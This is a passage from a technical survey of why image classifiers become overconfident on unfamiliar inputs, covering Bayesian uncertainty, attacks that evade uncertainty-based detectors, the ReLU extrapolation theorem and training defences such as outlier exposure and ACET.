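The proof depends mainly on the uncertainty condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It requires the versions to disagree wherever there is no data, and the theorem converts that disagreement into low confidence. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a network exists, and that uncertainty increases too slowly in some architectures to meet the condition. The proof also treats a training image's label as correct throughout the ball around it. This is reasonable for small balls,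 but a network that stayed confident over a huge ball would meet the definition while mislabelling many of the inputs inside it.

The invariance condition keeps the classifier useful. Without it, a model could be safe by rejecting everything except its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a toy problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. A finite training set covers almost none of either sphere, so a model without built-in rotation invariance would have to reject nearly every valid point. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training point per sphere. Nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged, so the best available evidence that networks have learned them is indirect, in that networks with low test error must have learned many of them.

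They also explain that an extra "don't know" class is no substitute, because training it properly would require examples from everywhere outside the data, which is an infinite set. The 2014 experiments that repeatedly retrained digit classifiers had run into this problem.

### A test with near-exact inference

Gal and Smith needed images with a known probability density to test whether a real network comes close to the ideal. They took a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space, kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small Gaussian on each code. The sum of these Gaussians is a known density. They sampled 5,000 codes from it and decoded them to make a training set called Manifold MNIST.

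They then trained a Bayesian version of LeNet on these images with HMC and computed its mutual information over a grid of codes. Across this grid, uncertainty was low where the density was high and rose as the density fell, much as the theorem requires.

They also attacked it with small input changes found by the momentum iterative method, which follows the gradient over many steps while keeping a running average of past directions. The method won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows how often the label changed.

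| Maximum change per pixel | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

Gal and Smith's attack was barely better than noise against HMC. But it drew a single new network from the posterior for each gradient, and one network's gradient may be a poor estimate of the average over many. Feng and colleagues later averaged ten networks at every step. With changes of up to 0.3 allowed, their attack cut an HMC network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST from 99.3% to 0.6%, about as low as for a network with fixed weights. They found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller limits either. A weak attack probably explains much of the resistance that Gal and Smith measured, although their synthetic dataset was also different.

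### Searching the map for holes

Dropout looked worse than HMC even on the map. Gal and Smith trained a dropout network on real MNIST digits, decoded a grid of latent codes and plotted the mutual information at each one. The scores were sensible near the data, but farther out there were holes where the score fell to about zero, although HMC gave a clearly positive score and the decoded images were nonsense. Smith and Gal had already searched the latent space and found one such image, a meaningless shape that their network confidently classified as a 2.

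Gal and Smith turned the holes into an attack that needs no gradients:

1. Collect a set of images and encode them in two dimensions.
2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the latent space.
3. Decode each grid point into an image and query the model for its uncertainty about that image.
4. Sort the grid points by their distance from the nearest encoded training image.
5. Keep the images from the farthest points at which the uncertainty is low.

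This procedure covers the whole map and then picks the worst places. It doesn't use earlier answers to choose later queries, unlike the evolutionary searches, which use them to move towards a higher score.

The dropout network assigned more than 90% probability to one class for 76% of the images that the attack produced, compared with 60% for the fast gradient method, which uses gradients. As Gal and Smith point out, these rates come from only 15 generated images, so the gap amounts to two or three images. The fast gradient method is also a weak comparison because it takes only a single step. The experiment shows that queries can find garbage images that the network classifies with high confidence, but it can't show which attack is better.

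A quarter of the images fell short even though the attack had selected points with low uncertainty, probably because mutual information measures disagreement, and versions can agree on being unsure, as in the bottom row of the table of two networks. Smith and Gal's maps contain large areas far from the data where the predictive entropy is high and the mutual information is low. An attacker who wants confident mistakes would do better to select for confidence directly.

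The grid attack doesn't scale, because ten points per dimension require 100 queries in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Anything beyond tiny images would need a search method such as CMA-ES. Gal and Smith tried the grid attack only on digits, and tested small perturbations instead on photographs of cats and dogs.

A two-dimensional map also covers only a thin slice of the 784-dimensional space of images. Any hole it shows is real, but a map without holes, like the one for HMC, doesn't rule out holes among the images this decoder can't produce.

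### Patching the holes with ensembles

Dropout misses uncertainty because it is a crude approximation of the posterior. The posterior may have many separate peaks, each a family of networks that fit the data differently. Dropout is a form of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and tends to cover only one peak. Smith and Gal took the holes as a sign that dropout does this, since networks near one peak may extrapolate alike while networks from other peaks would disagree with them.

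Fisher and Marzouk give this idea some theoretical support in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025). They restricted a network's inner weights to a fixed list of values, which let them calculate the distribution of its predictions exactly. In some settings, different weights with low training error produced clearly separate predictions, some of which an approximation with a single peak would miss.

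Both 2018 papers propose an ensemble of dropout networks, each started from different random weights in the hope that they reach different peaks. The ensemble's map has visibly fewer holes than a single dropout network's, and its scores track HMC more closely. An ensemble of networks without dropout left larger gaps. Gal and Smith say the ensemble fixes the holes "to a certain extent", but give no success rate for the grid attack against it. Smith and Gal add that the ensemble matches the true posterior only if the peaks are about equally likely and training reaches each of them about equally often.

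The reported numbers are for small changes to images. On digits, an ensemble of four dropout networks lowered the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% when changes were limited to 0.1, and from 91% to 79% when the limit was 0.175. On cats and dogs, an ensemble of five networks raised the AUROC for detecting altered photographs from 0.63 to 0.77. These gains are modest, and the attacks did not try to lower the uncertainty score.

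An attacker with query access can also search for inputs that the ensemble itself still gets confidently wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did much the same in 2014 when they evolved patterns against the average of three networks.

### Confidence puts a ceiling on the score

Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because it equals that entropy minus the average entropy, which can't be negative. When a search pushes the averaged confidence towards 100%, the entropy of the averaged prediction approaches zero, and so does the mutual information.

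With ten classes, the ceiling falls quickly:

| Averaged confidence | Largest possible mutual information |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.545 nats |
| 99% | 0.078 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.010 nats |

A ten-class prediction can have an uncertainty score of at most ln 10, or 2.303 nats. By rejecting images with high scores, a defender could still catch some fooling images that the classifier labels with 90% confidence, but at 99.9% confidence there is almost no uncertainty left to detect.

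An attacker who can see the averaged probabilities therefore does not need to see the uncertainty score. The searches from the earlier sections automatically lower that score when run on the average instead of a single network. Any protection has to come from the averaging, which makes high confidence harder to reach. If the average is 99%, at most a tenth of the versions can give the chosen class less than 90%. The attacker therefore has to find an image on which nearly all the versions make the same mistake. That can happen if the versions share features, or if their logits all grow with distance from the data.

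Randomness could still slow a search down. If a service runs only a few dropout passes per query, the same image gets a slightly different score each time, and this variation may hide the effect of changing one pixel. The attacker would then have to repeat queries or make larger changes. If the service averages many passes, the scores vary less, which helps the attacker as well as other users.

### Small changes that keep the score low

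Most attacks on uncertainty begin with a valid image and look for a small change that gives it the wrong label without raising the alarm. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, among them one by Feinman and colleagues that uses dropout. It runs the network repeatedly, 30 times in these tests, and adds up the variances of the class probabilities:

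U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²,

where F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one pass. For the two contradictory networks in the earlier example, U is 0.48. The detector rejects anything above a threshold, such as 0.02. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two scores usually rise and fall together.

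The detector caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs when the attack ignored it, even though Carlini and Wagner used an attack that they rated above all other published ones. Their first adaptive attack combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and followed its gradient. This attack largely failed, and the detector still caught 60%, because U depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, and the attack could not balance them against the size of the change.

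The attackers then removed the detector's score from the calculation. They sampled several networks, each with a fixed dropout pattern, and looked for a single change to the input that would make all of them give the chosen wrong label. If the networks all agree, the variance is small whatever formula the detector uses. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading the dropout detector required larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average change grew from 2.05 to 3.68 in pixel distance, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. Of the changes made against one network, 90% also fooled another trained on different data, and slightly larger changes raised this to 98%.

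For fooling images, which have no original to stay close to, that price disappears, and unanimity among the versions remains the only obstacle.

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) studied Gaussian processes, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples and become less certain as that similarity falls. They found that standard attacks usually shifted the model's uncertainty, and they tried rejecting any input whose uncertainty fell outside the range of 95% of ordinary inputs. This worked quite well on spam, gave mixed results on telling the digits 1 and 9 apart, and did badly on malware and on telling 3 from 8.

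A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, built the detector into the attack. For a valid input x, they looked for what they call high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples:

- minimise the size of the change δ,
- while the confidence in the wrong class at x + δ is above 0.95,
- and the uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at x.

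It is hard to search a Bayesian network directly for inputs that it misclassifies with high confidence and low uncertainty, because its uncertainty is a jagged function of the input. The attack therefore found such inputs on a Gaussian process, which is smoother, and then gave them to the network. Every attempt on the Gaussian process succeeded, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence hardly increased the change to the input. On telling 3 from 8, the average change per feature was 0.030, compared with 0.029 when only high confidence was required.

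The Bayesian network misclassified many of these inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. When the changes were made against an ordinary network instead, the Bayesian network's mistakes tended to come with high uncertainty. The attack needed no access to the Bayesian network. However, the evidence is limited to two-class tasks and Gaussian processes fitted to 750 examples.

This method would probably be a poor way to find fooling images. The Gaussian process has low uncertainty only near its training data, so requiring low uncertainty keeps the search close to valid inputs. The substitute is in effect closer to Gal and Smith's ideal than the network is, and it has few holes far from the data for the attacker to use.

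*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) attacks a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. The method, ACE, nudges correctly classified photographs towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it, and shrinks any nudge that would change the predicted label. In the black-box version, the attacker computes the nudges on a substitute ensemble of ten networks and queries the target only for labels. On ImageNet, ACE damaged the uncertainty estimates from plain confidence scores, dropout and deep ensembles. Under the strongest attack on one network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. The attacker needs to know the true labels, and the altered inputs are still ordinary photographs.

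### Unfamiliar images that pass as familiar

Two later studies make small changes to images that are already far from the training data. This is closer to the search for fooling images, although the studies start from recognisable letters, clothes or house numbers.

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained deep ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, rejecting any input classified with less than 90% confidence. Before any attack, the plain ensemble rejected only 44% of the letters and classified the rest as digits with at least 90% confidence. Training a few networks separately therefore did not come close to satisfying the theorem's uncertainty condition.

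The ensemble rejected 26% of inputs after small changes guided by gradients. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, such changes lowered the rejection rate from 53% to about 40%. Adding adversarially altered images to the training data helped a good deal. The best ensemble trained this way rejected 90% of the altered house numbers, down from 98%.

Those figures may overstate how well ensembles resist the attack. Zeng and colleagues gave the attack ten steps against detectors that use a single network, but only one step against ensembles. When the attack was allowed larger changes, the plain ensemble rejected up to 76% of house-number images, more than it had rejected before the attack. A competent attack should never do worse when allowed larger changes, so the single step had probably overshot.

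Feng and colleagues ran the broader test in 2024, comparing HMC, dropout and two other forms of variational inference. Half of the test images were familiar and half came from another dataset, such as pictures of clothes for a network trained on digits. The system rejects a growing share of the images, most uncertain first, and every image it accepts from the other dataset counts as an error. The score is the accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector scores about 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the familiar images first scores about 12.5%.

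They altered only the foreign images, using gradients to lower the network's uncertainty.

| Method | Digits v. clothes, no attack | Digits v. clothes, attack | CIFAR-10 v. house numbers, no attack | CIFAR-10 v. house numbers, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| Variational, over weights | 83.9% | 18.0% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 84.1% | 15.5% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

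Without an attack, all four methods are close to perfect on digits and hard to tell apart. Under attack, the three that need less computation reject nearly all the real digits before the clothes. HMC does much better, which fits Gal and Smith's view that more accurate inference leaves fewer gaps. But its score of 47.2% is slightly worse than random rejection, so on the whole it was no more uncertain about the altered clothes than about the digits.

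This also shows that the network has holes in image space, which the clean HMC map could not settle, and that gradients lead to them. The HMC network had only 100,000 weights because larger ones need a supercomputer, so nobody knows whether a larger one would do better.

Feng and colleagues attacked total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged prediction), not mutual information. *Beyond a Single Signal* cites work by Everett and colleagues in which mutual information detected unfamiliar inputs far better than total uncertainty did. That advantage can hold for unaltered inputs yet help little against this attack, because driving total uncertainty towards zero also drives mutual information towards zero.

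Both studies assume full access to the model. In principle an attacker could estimate the gradients from scores, but neither study measures how many queries that would take.

### Earlier claims, and what defenders do now

Several papers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attack without special training. Feng and colleagues checked the published code of four of them and found errors in each. One was Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs, where mutual information had detected altered images with an AUROC of up to 0.73, compared with about 0.07 for the entropy of the averaged prediction. The code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, leaked information between test images, and applied the softmax twice. With two classes, a second softmax turns a prediction of 99% into 73%, which distorts the gradients the attack relies on. With the errors corrected, neither score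 was better than guessing.

The reversal was even larger for HMC. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on digits under a standard attack, but with the code repaired, its accuracy was 2.2%. The coding errors don't affect Gal and Smith's theorem or the holes in the dropout maps, because neither involves gradients.

Some researchers still use dropout uncertainty to flag suspicious inputs. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) recommends this, reporting that the uncertainty rises sharply when standard attacks alter photographs of faces. Those attacks are designed to change the predicted label without taking the uncertainty score into account. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that dropout works well against such attacks but much worse when the attacker accounts for it.

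Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, accept that Bayesian networks are not robust by nature and add a model of the attacker. They describe an attack as a random process that turns a clean input x into the received input x′. One of their defences trains the network on a distribution of such attacks. The other leaves training alone and reasons backwards from x′ to the clean inputs that could have produced it. In its simplest form, it gives each training image a weight,

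weight of image i = probability of x′ given image i / sum of these probabilities over all training images,

and then averages the network's predictions for the training images using these weights.

This makes sense for altered photographs, which have an original to recover. A fooling image has no original, but the weights still add up to one, just as softmax probabilities do. Suppose the assumed attack is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are two training images, a cat at a distance of 2 from the input and a dog at a distance of 3. The weights are proportional to exp(−2²/2) and exp(−3²/2), so the cat gets 92% of the total. If the input moves until the distances are 20 and 21, both images become extremely unlikely sources, yet the cat's share rises to more than 99.9999%.

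The sum in the denominator is almost zero in the second case, which would show that the input is implausible, but the division removes this information from the answer. Arce and colleagues set this version aside for other reasons, mainly the computation it requires, and turn to training on simulated attacks. That approach doesn't need a model of which inputs are plausible, so it doesn't directly train the network to be uncertain about images unlike any in its training data.

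## Why confidence can grow with distance (from 2018)

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that many common networks become more confident, rather than less, as an input moves away from their training data. For almost any input, multiplying all its numbers by a large enough factor brings the confidence close to 100%.

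### Networks made of straight pieces

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x and two units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 4), logit = 2a − b.

When x is below 0, both units are off and the logit is 0. Between 0 and 4, only a is on and the logit is 2x. Above 4, both are on and the logit is 2x − (x − 4), or x + 4. The graph has three straight pieces, and the last one extends to infinity.

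The same happens in a large network. For a fixed set of active units, every layer computes weighted sums plus constants, so the whole network reduces to a single formula of the same form, Vx + a, called an affine formula, where V has one row of weights per class. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions, each with its own formula. Flat boundaries enclose each region, which makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.

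Convolutions, skip connections, and average and max pooling all fit this description. So does batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training. The theorem therefore covers VGG16 and ResNet-50.

More training data of the same kind doesn't change how a network behaves far from that data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits small ReLU networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3, using more and more training points. The error falls almost tenfold, but the number of breaks between straight pieces barely changes, because the extra data only moves the breaks to better places. Outside the training range, there is no data to produce a break, so the outermost pieces continue without end.

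### From scaling to certainty

Hein and colleagues assume that no two rows of V are identical in any region. For almost any input x, they then prove that some class's probability tends to 1 as the factor s in sx grows. The argument has four steps:

1. As s grows, the point sx moves along a straight line away from the all-zero input. It can't return to a region it has left, because regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there.
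2. In that last region each logit is a straight line in s, with a slope and a constant.
3. One class has the steepest slope. Exact ties occur only for a vanishingly small set of inputs, because the rows of V differ.
4. The gap between that class's logit and every other logit grows without limit, so the softmax gives the class a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the two logits in the last region are 0.3s + 1 and 0.1s + 2. The table also shows what happens if the defender divides both logits by 10 before the softmax, a common adjustment called temperature scaling.

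| Scale s | Logits | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 and 2.1 | 69.0% (second class) | 52.0% (second class) |
| 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 10 and 5 | 99.3% (first class) | 62.2% (first class) |
| 255 | 77.5 and 27.5 | almost 100% (first class) | 99.3% (first class) |

The second class leads at first because its constant is larger, but once the input is scaled far enough, only the slopes determine which class wins. The winning label may be unrelated to what the unscaled input shows. A temperature of 10 only raises the scale at which confidence reaches 99.3%, from s = 30 to s = 255. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment to the output can solve the problem and that the network itself has to change.

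The assumption about V can fail. In the two-unit network above, the logit is constant for negative x, so scaling a negative input leaves the confidence unchanged. Hein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the assumption fails in all the outer regions of a normally trained network, but they don't prove this.

### Networks that measure distance

Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. They compare an input x with stored training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, and the logit for class k is

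fₖ(x) = Σ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the sum runs over the examples. Far from all of them, every exponential is close to zero, so every logit is too, and the softmax returns an even split.

Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and A the largest total difference between two classes' weights. All the probabilities are within ε of 1/K if

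r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest example is 2.64 units away. Multiplying the weights by ten increases this distance only to 3.04, because the exponential shrinks quickly.

This guarantee depends on pixel distance, so the network can also assign low confidence to a familiar object shifted by a few pixels. Measuring distance in a deep network's features avoids that, but unfamiliar images can have features similar to those of familiar ones, as Li and colleagues' dog images did.

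### Images cannot be scaled forever

Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test how much scaling their ordinarily trained networks needed, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped every value back to the valid range and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence.

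The last column follows from the median factor. If noise values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 10 pushes 90% of them above the maximum of 1.

| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% | Above 95% after clipping | Values at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |

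The factors are small enough that an attacker who could submit values of any size would need only about five doublings, and so about five queries, to pass 28.1. ACET, a training method that the next section covers, raised the factor on three of the four datasets.

The clipped images are valid inputs, and nearly all of them fool the classifier. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because clipping moves an image off the line used in the proof. For house numbers, a typical clipped image is almost entirely white with a few coloured specks, much like a negative of SPOOF's nearly black canvases. The 99.9% may therefore reflect little more than this network's confidence about nearly white images.

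SPOOF's results also show that fooling images need not be far away in the theorem's sense. Gupta and colleagues changed about 630 pixels in the median image for ResNet-50. Even if all of those pixels were white, the image would be only about 43 units from black, while a plain grey image of the same size is 194 units from black. The search had found a direction in which confidence rises steeply, so the image did not have to be far from black.

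Kumano and colleagues' arithmetic for linear classifiers may explain why such directions are easy to find in high dimensions. Suppose the weights of two classes differ by 0.0001 at each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, with half the differences favouring each class. In random noise these differences mostly cancel, but setting the 75,264 numbers that favour one class to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a gap of 7.5 between the logits, or 99.9% confidence in that class. A real network's formula changes with the image, so this is only an illustration.

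### Inputs without a maximum

The theorem applies more directly to data with no natural upper limit. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) considers medical records, where a change of hospital or patients can produce values outside the training range. It proves that scaling a single feature can alone make confidence approach 100%, provided that no slope in the last region is zero and the classes' slopes for that feature all differ.

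*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to any group of features. Its example is a network that predicts disease scores from a brain scan and a time. If only the time grows, the scan adds a fixed amount to each unit in the first layer, which can be treated as part of the unit's constant. Time is then the network's only input, so the original proof applies. On synthetic and real data, the predictions come close to their limit within a few years of the times supplied to the model. A doctor could reasonably ask about such dates, so inputs this far away can occur without an attack.

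### Most unfamiliar images lower confidence

Other evidence suggests that confidence can fall with distance. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with distribution shifts such as added noise, sketches of ImageNet objects and unfamiliar product reviews. The more easily a small model could distinguish the new data from the training data, the closer the network's predictions came to a fixed output. For a classifier, that output gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is an even split if the classes are equally common.

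The weights in later layers respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training images occupy. The features of unfamiliar images line up with these directions less well, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone give roughly the label frequencies.

Kang and colleagues' findings are compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem. Multiplying an input by a huge factor makes the signal grow in the last region, whereas rotating a digit or adding noise changes the input's direction without making it vastly larger. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of length 1 or less. They averaged their measurements over whole datasets, and they name adversarial inputs as an exception.

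A designer can still use this tendency. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best fixed prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As images became less familiar, the network's predictions moved towards those values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier could not abstain and kept choosing labels.

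### Transformers

The proof does not cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input and so aren't made of affine pieces. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of features and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every feature leaves the result unchanged, so a logit can't keep growing as the image is scaled up.

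Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a general version of this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Some training sets make predictions grow without limit if the network has no layer normalisation. Adding a single such layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, and to many other architectures if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

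Their experiments on small networks support this. When they fitted a sine wave, a line and a parabola, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. On proteins larger than any in the training data, normalisation raised the share of variation the network explained from 31% to 50%.

A bounded logit can still produce very high confidence. ViT-B/16 normalises 768 features just before its last layer, so the feature vector has length at most √768, or 27.7. If the weight vectors for two classes differ by a vector of length only 0.5, their logits can differ by up to 13.9. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 11.5 over every other class is enough for 99% confidence. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove is also likely to be loose in practice, because it grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

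ViT-B/16 was nevertheless the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three classifiers to fool with nearly black images. Fooling images therefore do not require unlimited growth with distance, although it may well contribute to them in ReLU networks. Steep directions within the range of valid images are a more general explanation.

### Many networks far from the data

Comparing many versions of a network, as Bayesian methods do, only partly changes how confidence behaves far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, if no slope is zero, the uncertainty scores of ReLU ensembles and dropout networks settle at fixed values as one feature keeps growing. This holds for both mutual information and confidence.

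The fixed value of the mutual information can be high or low. If four of five networks predict "cat" with certainty and the fifth predicts "dog" with certainty, it is 0.50 nats, enough to flag the input. If all five predict "cat" with certainty, it is zero. With ten classes and winners chosen independently, all five networks would agree in one direction out of 10,000, and an attacker with tens of thousands of queries could find such a direction. Real ensembles probably agree more often, because their members learn similar features.

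Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed how to keep the averaged confidence below 100% for two classes. They replaced the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on them. They set its spread using a Laplace approximation, which lets a weight vary more if changing it hardly affects how well the network fits the data. The method needs no retraining and only has to be applied to the last layer.

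If the gap between the two logits has mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to s. The uncertainty in the slope also gets multiplied by s, so the standard deviation √v grows at the same rate. The ratio therefore levels off, and so does the confidence. For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most

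σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where μ is the list of average last-layer weights and λ is the variance in the direction in which those weights vary least. If the weights hardly vary in just one direction, λ is close to zero and the bound is close to 100%, so it may promise very little.

For more than two classes they had only experiments. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and measured the average confidence.

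| Training data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Gaussian last layer | Gaussian on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method works best on three datasets but fails almost completely on digits, so being "a bit" Bayesian isn't always enough. Kristiadi and colleagues also used noise images to choose how widely the weights could vary, so scaled noise is a fairly easy test for the method. The method can also lower confidence on ordinary images. In a two-class test on digits, average confidence on real digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

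### Making uncertainty grow faster

Confidence falls all the way to an even split only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig achieved this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding a random term to each logit. The term has a mean of zero and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the centre of the data. It behaves like the combined output of infinitely many extra ReLU units with untrained weights, placed farther and farther out, so there are always more units to add uncertainty however far away the input is.

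In the earlier example, the gap between the logits is 0.2s − 1. Suppose Gaussian weights give this gap a variance of 0.04s², and the extension adds 0.0001s³ to that variance.

| Scale s | Ordinary network | Gaussian weights | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.3% | 78.3% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 83.1% | 52.5% |

Kristiadi and colleagues use standard approximations for the averaged prediction to prove that, with the extension, confidence tends to 1/C for any number of classes C. In their tests on four image datasets, confidence fell to that level at modest scaling factors.

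The extension adds very little variance near the data, so on its own it hardly affects images with pixel values in the normal range. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied it to the features in the hidden layers, where an image can be far from the training data even though its pixels are not. The average FPR95 over five sets of unfamiliar images fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for the digit classifier, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. These figures are for the version tuned on noise images, which was slightly worse calibrated on familiar images.

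The proof applies as an input moves infinitely far from the training data, but fooling images stay within the range of valid pixel values. An attacker can search that range for images whose features look ordinary in every layer, and the extension adds little uncertainty for those images. Tests on scaled noise and standard datasets don't cover this kind of search.

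## Training classifiers to be unsure (from 2018)

In ordinary training, every input has a correct label, so nothing discourages the classifier from being confident on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Several groups have tried to discourage this by adding unfamiliar inputs to the training set and rewarding the classifier for dividing its probability evenly among the classes on those inputs. The basic method doesn't change the network's structure or increase the computation needed to classify an image. But training can include only a few of the endless kinds of unfamiliar input.

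### Pictures and noise without a label

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018. They trained on the usual labelled images together with a large collection of outliers, which are real pictures of other things. Li and colleagues write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With K classes, it is

average of −ln p(correct class) over familiar images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ over outliers,

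where α sets how much the outliers count. The second part is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K.

Hein and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, in the paper that contains their theorem about ReLU networks. Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses noise, which requires fewer assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Half of the noise images are training photographs with shuffled pixels, and the other half are random static. CEDA blurs all the noise images so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, then stretches the contrast back to the full range. Each training batch contains as many noise images as photographs.

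CEDA's penalty for a noise image is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence. This is also lowest at an even split, but it barely grows once confidence is already high. With ten classes, if confidence rises from 99% to 99.99% and the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, the penalty in outlier exposure grows from 6.1 to 10.3, while CEDA's grows by only 0.01. CEDA therefore does little to lower the confidence of a network that is already almost certain, so it probably matters that Hein and colleagues applied it from the start of training.

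Unlike the retraining experiments of 2014, neither method adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that the classifier still has only its listed classes to choose from. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure helped the network detect most of the unfamiliar kinds of object they tried, but made it generalise less well to familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, which do have a correct label.

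### Training on the worst nearby noise

CEDA makes a classifier unsure about the noise images it sees, but an attacker can look for a confident answer close to one of them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) runs that attack during training. Its loss is

average of −ln p(correct class) over photographs + λ × average over noise images z of [the largest ln pₖ(u), over all classes k and all images u near z],

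where "near" means that no pixel value differs from z by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CEDA is the same formula with u fixed at z. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and trained as follows:

1. Draw a batch of photographs and an equal number of noise images.
2. Change each noise image in 40 small steps that follow the classifier's gradient towards higher confidence, staying within the limit of 0.3.
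3. Update the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels on the photographs and lower the confidence on the altered noise.
4. Return to step 1.

They tested the finished classifiers with a stronger, 200-step version of the attack. The table shows average confidence for the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

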